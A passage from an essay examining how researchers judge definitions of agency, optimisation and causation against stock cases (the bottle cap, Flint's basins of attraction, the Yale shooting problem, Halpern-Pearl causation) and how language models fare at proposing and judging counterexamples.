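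The last row concerns the S that Sahbane and colleagues trained. Once its policy is frozen, it keeps defending even if T is certain to hold back. Some trained systems adapt better. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 comes close to being an agent by itself because it adapts to what its prompt says about the situation. They told it to get a user to say "banana", and it stopped hinting once the user had said the word.

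The target has to be an agent too. A thermostat with a candle under it acts as though the room is hot, and would have acted differently if it had detected a cold room, so it passes both halves of the test for belief. But it isn't an agent by itself, so it has no beliefs in this framework, and a child who holds the candle there doesn't deceive it. If targets didn't have to be agents, the child would be deceiving the thermostat.

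## Whether agreement on the cases led to acceptance

The causal definition of deception takes its notion of an agent from Kenton and colleagues, even though their definition classifies a thermostat and a plug cut to fit a pipe the same way. Researchers evidently don't choose a definition solely for how it classifies cases. The best record of how much these classifications matter comes from online discussions of a related concept, optimisation, which roughly means pushing the world towards outcomes that rank highly by some standard. One researcher published two awkward cases, another proposed a definition to handle them, and many readers responded.

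### A bottle cap and a liver

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan worried that programmers might build systems containing optimisers without realising it. For example, a network trained to earn reward might itself search for actions that score well on another measure that matched the reward only during training. Filan wanted a definition of optimisation that someone could apply by reading a program, without running it.

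Several existing definitions compare the world with and without the system. Under these definitions, a system optimises for a goal to the extent that the world does better by that goal than it would if the system didn't exist or had its parts scrambled at random. Filan offered two false positives. Suppose a bottle of water in a rucksack stays full on 99% of trips with its cap on and 5% of trips without it. The cap raises the chance by 94 percentage points, but it is only a rigid object that somebody else shaped for the purpose. Filan's liver also greatly increases his bank balance, since without it he would be dead and earning nothing. It is hard to imagine a liver that would do much more for his finances, yet his liver isn't optimising for money.

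Filan, who credited the cap largely to Abram Demski, considered it the weaker case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had proposed a definition of this kind that could exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimiser", whereas a liver has no such simple description.

The cap nonetheless became the better-known example. Evan Hubinger and colleagues used it prominently in their work on learned optimisation to show why a system's internal workings might matter as well as its behaviour. Filan's readers also tried to repair the definitions. One imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on through far more kinds of interference than an ordinary cap, so perhaps an optimiser is something that succeeds in a wide range of circumstances.

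### Flint's definition

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) uses a similar idea to define an optimising system. Such a system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it along the way.

Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly changes it to reduce (x² − 2)², subtracting 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) at each step. From 1, it moves to 1.004 and gradually approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next value is 2.916, and the estimate gradually comes back down to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. (Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, which is too generous. From −1 the program settles on −1.414, and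 from 100 it overshoots further at each step until it fails.)

The same definition gives these verdicts on physical systems:

| System | Where it can start | Where it goes | Optimising system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Anywhere in the valley | The bottom | Yes, weakly |
| Ball in a valley, with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Anywhere in the valley, even behind a barrier | The bottom | Yes, more strongly |
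| Tree in fertile ground | Any living seed or tree | A full-grown tree | Yes |
| Capped bottle of water | Water inside | Water inside | No |
| Billiard balls in motion | Any positions | A different place after every nudge | No |

The capped bottle fails for two reasons. Its target set is no smaller than its basin, since the water stays where it is, and a water molecule moved outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

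Flint counts a person trying to make money, together with the economy, as an optimising system, because the person can overcome many obstacles to making it. He rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that does the optimising, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that a liver clearly does optimise for some things, such as keeping the body stable. He had denied only that it optimises for income. Flint's definition applies to whole systems and not to their parts, so it can't be used to draw that distinction, and it settles only one of Filan's two cases.

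The tree shows why Flint prefers whole systems. A tree cut down at the base may sprout a new trunk and grow again, but it can't be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Natural selection may explain why the seed exists, but it doesn't drive this tree's growth. The tree's DNA isn't a separate optimiser either, since every cell has a copy and needs the rest of the cell's machinery to use it.

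Flint accepts the verdict on the ball and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. The ball still rolls to the bottom of the valley from a different starting position, but not if it is reshaped into a cube, whereas the robot can also lift it over a barrier. The robot is also easier to redirect, since flipping one sign in its code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, while no microscopic change would make the ball roll there by itself. Flint suggests that this property, retargetability, may be close to what people mean by an agent.

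Calling the ball an optimising system is easier to accept than calling it an agent, because nearly everyone has firm expectations about whether a ball is an agent and few had any about the new term "optimising system". Flint also chose most of the examples, so their agreement with intuition is weaker evidence for the definition. Readers soon supplied their own examples.

### What readers made of it

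Many readers were enthusiastic about Flint's definition of optimisation. One called it their favourite formalisation so far, and another thought it felt much better than past attempts. A newsletter summary for AI safety researchers first noted that a natural definition counts a bottle cap as an optimiser, then presented Flint's definition as the solution and explained how it avoids this.

Even there, the verdict on the cap was not the main reason for approval. The newsletter's author liked the definition because robustness to disturbance captures how well a system generalises, and because it doesn't require a sharp line between agent and environment. The author had also used it successfully to explain several other ideas about AI. Other readers praised the range of examples and the links to earlier work. Forum commenters aren't a representative sample of researchers, but their comments show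 what some interested readers cared about.

New counterexamples also appeared quickly. One reader asked about a metal bar, which moves towards a uniform temperature from almost any starting pattern of hot and cold, and does so again if someone warms one end. Flint had discussed a similar case, the universe running down into disorder, and excluded it because disordered configurations make up nearly all the possible ones, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin.

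Whether that reply works for the bar depends on how we count configurations. Suppose, as a crude model, that the bar's heat comes in 100 distinct packets, each in either the left or right half. The bar is nearly uniform if each half has between 40 and 60 packets. Only 21 of the 101 possible splits meet this condition, but they include about 96% of the arrangements of the packets. So the target is small, and the bar is an optimising system, only if we count temperature patterns (the splits) rather than arrangements.

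Counting arrangements also creates a problem for closed physical systems. Another reader pointed out that such a system never moves into a smaller set of arrangements, because its entropy doesn't decrease. If a growing tree is an optimising system, a mushroom growing from spores in a sealed box of soil and air should be one too, but counting arrangements excludes it along with the metal bar. Flint suggests assuming an outside source of power, which helps with a tree in sunlight but not with the mushroom, which has no such source.

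A third reader showed that an observer can make almost anything look like a powerful optimiser by adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero. We can do this to the bottle cap by fitting it with ten spring-loaded buttons that pop up when released. The capped bottle then moves from any of 1,024 combinations of button positions to a single one, while the water stays inside. This makes it an optimising system whose target includes the water being in the bottle. The reader suggested requiring the simplest set of variables, but suspected that the verdict would still depend on the observer's assumptions. Abel and colleagues raised the same problem about the frame for agency.

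Readers also found false negatives. A program can find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by calculating the slope, 2x − 6, and solving for where it is zero. This seems like optimisation, but it happens in one step, so there is no running estimate that could recover from a disturbance. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI system whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which abandons that goal once anything disturbs the set. Its target set is identical to its basin, so the clause that correctly excludes the capped bottle wrongly excludes this system too.

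A later review of Flint's essay judged the definition differently, without discussing the cap or the liver. The reviewer noted that it was essentially the idea of an attractor, long familiar in mathematics, and concluded that its value had to lie in its applications. The reviewer's main objection was that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer towards its goal without knowing in advance what sort of world it is in. A theory of "optimisation risk" that ignored learning would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming along with AI, though each needs a very different solution.

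About 85 later posts and comments link to Flint's essay, the most recent from May 2026. These links show that people kept finding the essay worth discussing, but not that they accepted its definition, since they include prize announcements and a 2021 post that proposes another definition of an optimiser. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki about the foundations of agency, no formal definition of an optimising system is currently accepted. The page still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases, but it accepts attractors such as the ball in the valley as optimisers, though boring ones.

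### Filan's false negatives

Reviewing his own argument, Filan wrote that its main contribution was the question it raised. He wanted a definition that referred to a system's mechanism, or at least corresponded to it, and he knew of none that had been developed. He also thought that his post hadn't started a fruitful public conversation, although it might have changed how people thought about optimisation. It is unclear whether he wrote this before or after Flint's essay appeared, but Flint's definition wouldn't have met his requirement, because it concerns how a system behaves when disturbed. Someone might be able to predict that behaviour from the system's program, but the definition doesn't specify what to look for in the program.

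In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan (2024) then criticized the older definitions from the opposite direction, using a type of thought experiment from the debate about moral responsibility. In it, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot him if she had decided not to. She seems responsible for the shooting even though she couldn't have avoided it.

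In Filan's version, he is playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him and will take over if Filan dies, vanishes or starts playing terrible moves. Suppose Filan wins 70% of such games and Shin would win 99%, so that removing Filan would raise his side's chance of winning by 29 percentage points. Definitions that compare the world with and without him therefore imply that he is optimising to lose.

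One reader defended the definitions by questioning what Filan's goal was. If he wanted his side to win by any means, then failing to let Shin play was a mistake, and if he wanted to win by himself, Shin's presence doesn't matter. But the same reader saw that this defense doesn't help when someone is misinformed. Suppose Alice has lived her whole life in a room with a button that destroys beautiful paintings, and people have given her overwhelming evidence that it creates them. Under a definition based only on results, pressing the button would mean that she wants to destroy paintings. To avoid this conclusion, one has to consider what usually happens in worlds where people have such evidence, which requires assumptions about how likely those worlds are. Using the observer's assumptions would make anyone with different ones look foolish, while using Alice's would require a way to find out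 what she believes.

Filan thought Flint's definition handles the Go case well, at least against a weaker opponent. With Shin in the room, the whole system moves towards a win even more reliably. But the definition would give the same result if Filan were playing at random and Shin were correcting him, so it gets the case right without identifying who is trying to win. Counterfactual adaptation identifies Filan as the one trying to win, because he would play differently if someone told him that the player with less territory would now win.

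### Why researchers adopted the causal definition

Kenton and colleagues called Flint's definition insightful but decided against it because it doesn't say which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint's idea of redirecting the system didn't help them find the agent's decisions in a causal model, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome. They also set aside a list of properties proposed by Richard Ngo, including self-awareness and planning, because it described a stronger sense of agency than they needed. Of their objections to earlier definitions, only the one about the rock in the pipe was about a wrong verdict on a case.

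Another reason they preferred their own definition was that it fits well with existing formal work on incentives, which also depends on what a system would do in other circumstances. This mattered because they wanted to analyse both the intentions and the incentives of artificial agents.

Later researchers have used Kenton and colleagues' definition for much the same purpose. Ward and colleagues, two of whom had worked on that definition, needed a way to infer intentions from behaviour. They cite Kenton and colleagues for the idea that agents adapt, then represent an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every possible change in its environment. This gives them a test that they can apply to trained systems. They don't say whether Kenton and colleagues were right about thermostats.

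One such system learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs right, avoiding obstacles, to reach a coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the system, it ignored it and continued to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. A system trained with coins in many different places did change its route, so it intended to get the coin.

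Ward and colleagues used test cases to support their own proposed definition of intention. In one case from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car out of nervousness, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't kill him intentionally. The definition gives the same result, because it depends on what Louis believes about the pedestrian. Ward and colleagues didn't need to argue for Kenton and colleagues' definition in this way, since they were only using it.

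*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) takes this representation of an agent from Ward and colleagues and from Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. It calls an agent robustly capable if its policy is best after every possible change, and uses this to prove results about when people can get an AI system to report what it knows. The paper adds that its results also apply to systems that aren't agents, so the definition of an agent doesn't have to sort agents from non-agents correctly for its purposes.

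*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions the thermostat as a contrast to the adaptable agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem, which must have a model of the world. The theorem also gives a way to recover that model from an agent's behaviour. The survey's example is an agent that wants to cure a patient and privately believes that treatment A works 70% of the time. An experimenter offers it treatment B and gradually raises B's known success rate. The agent will switch to B when the rate passes 70%, which reveals its belief about A. The theorem's concept of an agent is a good example of what Carnap meant by a fruitful concept, and it would be just as fruitful if people continued to disagree about whether thermostats are agents.

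The clearest sign that verdicts on the cases influenced adoption comes from outside the original group. Miehling and colleagues, at IBM, chose Kenton and colleagues' causal definition because it describes what an agent does and makes no claim about experience, while still having something in common with human agency. After adding their own conditions, they remark that the result "naturally excludes" thermostats and objects that achieve outcomes by accident. They evidently count this as an advantage, but they don't give it as their reason for starting with that definition, and they go on to treat agency as a spectrum.

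MacDermott and colleagues, who also include two of the original authors, wanted a spectrum too. They object that the causal definition gives only a yes or no, and that someone has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms. They justify their own measure mainly by general requirements, not by verdicts on particular objects. One requirement is that the score shouldn't depend on the scale used for utility. For example, if a mouse always goes to the cheese, and cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, a standard formula predicts the mouse's choice with probability 0.88. Doubling the values to 2 and −2 raises that probability to 0.98, so the mouse would seem more goal-directed just because the scale had changed. A requirement like this rules out a whole class of mistakes, and people can accept it without relying on intuitions about a particular case.

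Another wiki page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, shows the same priorities. It bases a definition of optimisation on order theory, the mathematics of rankings, because this captures many intuitive properties of optimisation in a very general way. The hope is to prove theorems with this definition and then apply them to particular AI systems.

These papers suggest that researchers take up a definition when it lets them define or prove something else. They can't show how common this is, because several of them share authors with the original paper, and people who disliked its verdicts may never have cited it. Ward and colleagues, like most people who cite a definition, say that they are following it but not why they prefer it to others. Surveying researchers about why they chose the definitions they use would provide much better evidence.

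### Doubts about sorting cases at all

Some people think that deciding which things are agents is a mistake in the first place. On a forum, someone asked for a definition of "agent" and listed 20 candidates, including a thermostat, a dog, Amazon, the United Kingdom and evolution. One commenter replied that agents are a cluster of things with shared properties, such as learning and planning, and that there probably isn't a natural, sharp definition. The commenter would rather have discussed the properties of particular algorithms that matter for safety, but answered "for fun". The dog and Amazon were agents and evolution was not. The thermostat was a very weak agent or not an agent. For the United Kingdom, thinking in terms of agents was sometimes useful and sometimes not. (The list skipped from 15 to 17, and the commenter noted that it had no 16th item.)

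Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a more developed version of this view. They propose seven dimensions of agency rather than a single correct definition, because people use the concept for different purposes. The dimensions are representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy, and each system has a profile across them. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency because it only gives a fixed response to a stimulus. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has somewhat more. So does a sponge larva, which can't plan but can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef.

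A profile is more informative than a yes or no. Two systems can both be borderline for different reasons, and someone worried about an AI system may care much more about its planning than about its autonomy. But the profiles would need numbers to compare systems precisely, and Chai and Railton don't say how to measure the seven dimensions.

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell makes a similar point about biology in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). He thinks that all living things can act for reasons of their own, but he is wary of rigid definitions because people use them as pass-or-fail checklists, and he doesn't think agency is that kind of phenomenon. His colleague Henry Potter would try to make agency a scientific concept by finding ways to measure its different dimensions.

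Leaving a concept loose also has drawbacks. In the same essay, the philosopher James DiFrisco complains that much work on biological agency exploits the word's ambiguity to suggest that simple organisms have more sophisticated minds than anyone has shown. He and his colleague Richard Gawne have called biological agency "a concept without a research program". A strict definition would at least clarify what someone was claiming about a bacterium.

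People who doubt the value of sorting borderline cases still rely on clear ones. Chai and Railton say that the larva and the vacuum cleaner are fundamentally different from a grain of sand in a current, even if all three move in similar patterns. Quanta Magazine's essayist says that hurricanes, unlike living things, have no goals, although Babcock and McShea would grant a hurricane some agency. If a method of scoring the seven dimensions gave the grain of sand higher scores than the larva, Chai and Railton would presumably change the method.

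## How logic and causation research scored theories on shared examples

Researchers who study agency and deception mostly use their stock cases informally. In the 1980s, by contrast, logicians working on AI collected small problems, agreed on the answers, and expected every new theory to reproduce them. Causation researchers have likewise spent decades testing formal definitions on the same few stories about stone-throwers, poisoners and forest fires.

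### The gun that unloads itself

Default reasoning means drawing a conclusion that the evidence supports but doesn't guarantee, and withdrawing it if new information undermines it. For example, a student who usually meets her advisor on Thursdays expects to meet him next Thursday, until she hears he will be away. Classical logic can't represent this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Several researchers therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which it can.

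They hoped that these logics would solve the frame problem, the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged. If John wakes up and then eats breakfast, he is still awake, but in classical logic this follows only if someone adds an axiom saying so. A realistic description of one morning would need a huge number of such axioms. John McCarthy instead proposed a single rule that a fact stays true through an event unless the event is abnormal for that fact. A technique he called circumscription then assumes no more abnormality than the axioms require.

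Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a story that became known as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

1. The victim is alive at the start.
2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the victim with a loaded gun kills him, and is abnormal for his being alive.
4. A fact stays true through any event that isn't abnormal for it.

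Someone loads the gun, waits, and shoots. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the victim ought to die. But two histories fit the axioms with as little abnormality as possible:

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended history | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | The shot ends the victim's life |
| Unintended history | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | The gun stops being loaded during the wait |

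Every history contains an abnormality. If the gun stays loaded during the wait, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal, and if it doesn't, the wait is abnormal. Circumscription prefers one history to another only if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's. Here each history has one abnormality, and the two differ, so neither history is preferred. We can derive only what is true in both, so we can conclude that the victim ends up alive or dead, but not which.

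Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in two other leading nonmonotonic logics, one of which McDermott had helped to create. A tiny example was enough to show that these logics mishandled persistence over time. Many people had assumed they would handle it, but few had written out the axioms and checked what followed.

Yoav Shoham proposed choosing the history in which abnormality comes as late as possible. That selects the intended history, since the shot comes after the wait. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that it could express the same preference. Hanks and McDermott weren't satisfied, because the intended conclusion now depended entirely on the preference for late abnormality. They thought the complicated new axiom merely rationalised conclusions that people had to justify on other grounds.

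A theory can pass the original test and still fail on a slightly different story. Suppose the shooter waits twice, and we learn that the victim survived. The gun must have become unloaded during one of the waits. Nothing suggests which, but Shoham's preference implies that it was the second. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, Baker and Ginsberg proposed a solution meant to explain past events as well as predict later ones. They noted that the shooting problem had already produced so many responses that it was hard to imagine what another could contribute.

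### Twenty-five problems with official answers

In 1989 Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems in nonmonotonic reasoning, with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Every future theory was supposed to give the same answers. At least one dissertation, *The Modal Logic Z Applied to Lifschitz's Benchmark Problems* (1993), worked through the problems to show what that logic could do.

In the first problem, A and B are heavy blocks. Heavy blocks are normally on the table, but A isn't. The official answer is that B is on the table, because one exception shouldn't affect what we conclude about anything else. In the thirteenth problem, Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, and the official answer is to conclude nothing about whether Republican Quakers are pacifists.

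Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, asked whether people reason this way. They gave 80 psychology students everyday versions of the first four problems. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, a Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the student has to decide where the Black & Decker drill is. Across all versions, 58.5% of responses matched the official answers, 10% treated the second object as another exception, 13.9% were something else, and 17.6% were "can't tell".

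The results depended on details that the logics ignore. Students gave fewer official answers when they knew where the exceptional object was, and when the two objects had more in common:

| What the student knew about the exception | Few similarities | Many similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it wasn't in the usual place | 76% | 52.5% |
| Where it was instead | 60.5% | 45% |

In a pilot study, half the students reached a conclusion about the Republican Quakers, although the list's required answer was to suspend judgement. Those students split evenly between calling them pacifists and calling them hawks, so as a group they favoured neither answer.

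The students' answers about the drills are hard to dismiss as bad reasoning, because if two drills have a lot in common and one is on the workbench, the other may well be there too. Elio and Pelletier also pointed out that researchers justified nonmonotonic logic by how well people cope with defaults in everyday life, yet relied on their own introspection to decide what people would conclude. A perfect score on the list would show that a logic agreed with its designers' colleagues about 25 problems, but not whether the shared answers were right or what the logic would imply about other problems.

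### Proving where a theory works

Erik Sandewall proposed a general framework for assessing the range of problems to which a logic applies, as Doherty and Łukaszewicz explain in *Circumscribing features and fluents*. The researcher first defines a class of problems by their features, such as whether actions can have more than one possible result. An account of how the world works, separate from the logic, determines the correct conclusions for every problem in the class. The researcher then tries to prove that the logic gives exactly those conclusions.

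Shoham's preference passes one test and fails another. It might be correct whenever someone knows the starting situation and predicts forward from it, but not when the problem includes later observations, such as the victim's survival.

In *The Event Calculus Assessed*, Brandano proved that the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about actions, applies without adjustment to one named class in Sandewall's taxonomy. Such a proof covers every case in the class, including those nobody has thought of. It still relies on human judgement, because somebody has to decide whether the separate account of the world is correct and whether a practical problem belongs to the class.

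Sandewall kept using examples, and compiled a test suite of about a dozen problems, beginning with the Yale shooting. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, used the suite to demonstrate a different approach to the frame problem, with axioms that list what could explain a change. For instance, one axiom might be that a loaded gun becomes unloaded only if somebody unloads or fires it, so the wait in the Yale shooting can't unload the gun.

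Researchers disagreed about how to measure progress. In notes for an *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation*, the organiser refers to the "miserable state" of research on nonmonotonic reasoning and action, and asks whether philosophers' theories of scientific progress could help. The narrow technical version of the frame problem is now largely solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. The shooting problem helped, because it led researchers to give up a solution that didn't work. But a count of solved examples would have included Shoham's preference as a success, and researchers could learn where it applied only by looking beyond the example.

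### The match and the antidote

Research on actual causation is about whether one particular event caused another, such as whether faulty brakes caused yesterday's accident. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B wouldn't have happened without A. In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it clearly caused the bottle to shatter.

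In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that represents a situation by variables and equations. It applies the but-for test after hypothetically changing other variables. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Further conditions prevent the same reasoning from counting Billy's throw as a cause.

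Those conditions were too weak. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition implies that A's loading caused the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had fired and C hadn't. In 2005 Halpern and Pearl therefore required a cause to still be enough for the effect when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we stop C but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

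A pair of examples caused deeper trouble. In one, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. In the other, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The equations are:

- fire = lightning OR match
- survival = no poison OR antidote

Everything on the right-hand side of the equation is true in both stories. The lightning seems to be a cause of the fire, but most people say that the antidote didn't cause the victim to survive. Halpern (2008) points out in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that any definition that uses only the equations must give the same verdict on both. A single counterexample might have led to another adjustment of the conditions, but the pair showed that no such adjustment could get both cases right.

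Halpern addressed this problem in 2008 by allowing only imagined situations that are at least as normal as the actual one. We can still show that the fire depends on the lightning, because imagining that nobody dropped a match is normal, but showing that survival depends on the antidote requires imagining a poisoning, which the rule excludes because it is less normal than what happened.

The numbers in the paper don't quite produce this result. Halpern ranks coffee with neither substance at 0, coffee with one of them at 1, and coffee with both at 2, where higher means less normal. The actual coffee contains only antidote and the imagined coffee contains only poison, so both have rank 1, the imagined situation is allowed, and the antidote still counts as a cause. Ranking coffee with only poison above coffee with only antidote fixes the problem and is reasonable, but it shows how easily someone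 could choose the ranks to fit the verdict.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows us only to hold other variables at their actual values while we change the supposed cause, whereas the two earlier versions of the definition also let us imagine those variables taking values they didn't have. For Suzy, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Without her throw, the bottle would then have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because nothing we can hold fixed makes the outcome depend on it.

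| Event | Expected verdict | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| A loading B's gun | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lightning, with the match | Cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Antidote, with no poison | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

The 2015 definition is simpler than the earlier ones and needs less computation to check. It also seems to handle the antidote, which is no longer a cause by itself. But the last two rows still have to match. Halpern says what we ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition. If we use that to count the lightning as a cause, we have to count the antidote as one too, so separating the two still requires a notion of what is normal.

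### Five ranch hands and four billion rules

In *Actual causation*, Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010) objected to the practice of scoring theories on shared examples. They argued that researchers were generalising from intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that larger cases raise new puzzles. They also saw no reason to treat philosophers' intuitions as authoritative.

If two yes-or-no causes determine a yes-or-no outcome, there are 16 possible rules for how they do so. With three causes there are 256 rules, and with five there are about 4.3 billion. Many of the five-cause rules differ only in how we label the causes and their values, but more than half a million remain even if we ignore those differences. Most of the famous stories have only two or three causes, so they cover a small share of the possible rules.

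In one example, five ranch hands vote on whether to stay by the campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they get their way. If the last four agree against the first, the first gets his way. Otherwise, the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so they all go. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, all five votes are causes of going, including the three against it. Under the 2015 definition, only the first vote is a cause. None of the three definitions matches Halpern's own intuition that the first two votes are the causes.

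He replies that the model leaves out how the votes produced the result. If we add variables that record which part of the rule applied, all three definitions count exactly the first two votes as causes. Halpern (2014) answers a series of counterexamples this way in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. For each, he finds two stories that fit the description but prompt different intuitions, and adds variables to distinguish them.

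This works well for a lamp with three switches, each with three positions. In one story, the lamp lights if at least two switches are in the same position. In the other, it lights if some position is unused. These conditions are equivalent, but a switch that matches neither of the others seems irrelevant in the first story and relevant in the second, a difference the equation alone doesn't capture.

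The reply is less convincing as a general defence. Halpern acknowledged in 2008 that his formalism can't determine which model is right, although it helps people state precisely how their models differ. Someone who adds variables until the verdict looks right is choosing the model after seeing the answer, and a defender of a definition of agency might do the same. The reply also deals with counterexamples one by one, but the objection was about all the cases nobody had examined.

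Halpern's theorems answer that objection better. He proves that whenever a single event passes the but-for test, all three definitions count it as a cause. He also proves that the 2015 version is stricter than the other two, since any event it counts as part of a cause is a cause under both. These results hold for every model of the kind he considers, however many variables it has, but they can't show that the stricter verdicts are better. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that it is useful.

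Researchers have kept refining the definitions within the same formalism, and Hitchcock (2021) lists an "incomplete selection" of 15 such works. In his 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Halpern tried several more conditions about normality. Rosenberg and Glymour argue in a review of the book that all of them fail on Suzy and Billy, which the 2015 definition gets right without a normality condition. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, for example, we have to imagine that she didn't throw and that Billy threw and missed. Billy never misses, so that situation is less normal than what actually happened. Halpern replies that it isn't so abnormal, but Rosenberg and Glymour think he says this only because he needs it to be true.

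Rosenberg and Glymour also describe a case that the literature seems to have overlooked, even though it has only three variables. A gang leader shoots a man, and a henchman who always does what the leader does shoots him at the same moment. Either shot would have killed him. Under the 2015 definition, the leader's shot is a cause of death, but the henchman's isn't even part of one. If the leader hadn't fired, neither would the henchman, so the leader's shot passes the but-for test by itself. Halpern accepts this verdict, and it would make sense for a machine in which one faulty component makes another misbehave, since replacing the first would fix both. Rosenberg and Glymour find it morally intolerable for the henchman. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the henchman's shot is a cause, because the man's death would have depended on it if the leader hadn't fired. The 2015 revision improved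 the verdicts on several well-known examples but made this one worse, a problem those examples didn't reveal.

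## Scoring definitions proposed by machines

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of causation in 2001, and critics were still finding counterexamples after the 2015 revision. A language model can propose a definition, think of a counterexample and write a repair within minutes. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, and notes that journals already receive many AI-generated papers of doubtful quality. If models start proposing thousands of definitions of agency and deception, nobody will have time to read them all. Scoring them automatically on the stock cases would save a lot of work if the scores were meaningful.

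### The counterexample game

Drucker and Mahowald had language models play both Socrates and Polemarchus. They chose 20 concepts, including "friend", "game", "to cheat" and "to lie". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each, defining a friend, for example, as a person you like who also likes you. One copy of a model described a realistic counterexample to the definition, another copy repaired the definition, and the process repeated. Drucker and Mahowald told the models not to switch to a different concept, make the definition trivial or merely list exceptions.

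They ran the game in two versions:

| | Mixed models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in random order | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Rounds in each game | 50 | 10 |
| Games for each concept | 6 | 6 |
| Total rounds | 6,000 | 1,200 |
| Valid counterexamples, according to Opus 4.5 | 21% | 36% |

A counterexample was valid if the definition got the case wrong. Players saw all the earlier rounds in half the games and only the current definition in the other half, but this made almost no difference.

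Opus 4.5 did most of the judging. To check it, five people (Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students) judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of Opus's own games. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus accepted 60%. They disagreed with Opus in 108 of the 300 judgements, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted. In one of these counterexamples, Opus argued that children's make-believe is a game without fixed rules, citing developmental psychologists and game theorists. Four of the five people didn't think make-believe without rules was a game.

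If the people were right, about two thirds of these counterexamples showed no real problem with the definition, but the player repairing it had to change it anyway.

But the people often disagreed with one another too. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two raters who each accepted 32% of the counterexamples at random would still agree on 56.5% of them (0.32² + 0.68²). If they actually agreed on 70%, kappa would be

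(0.70 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.31.

The ten pairs of human raters had kappas between 0.10 and 0.38. The raters disagreed, for instance, about a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again". Three thought this was an accusation that the definition of "accuse" missed, one thought the definition covered it, and one found the definition ambiguous.

Opus had a kappa of 0.42 with the human raters' majority verdict, and between 0.23 and 0.46 with each rater. It therefore agreed with the raters about as closely as they agreed with each other, but it was much more lenient. Leniency is a better fault than random judgement because a stricter threshold could correct some of it.

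### Longer definitions

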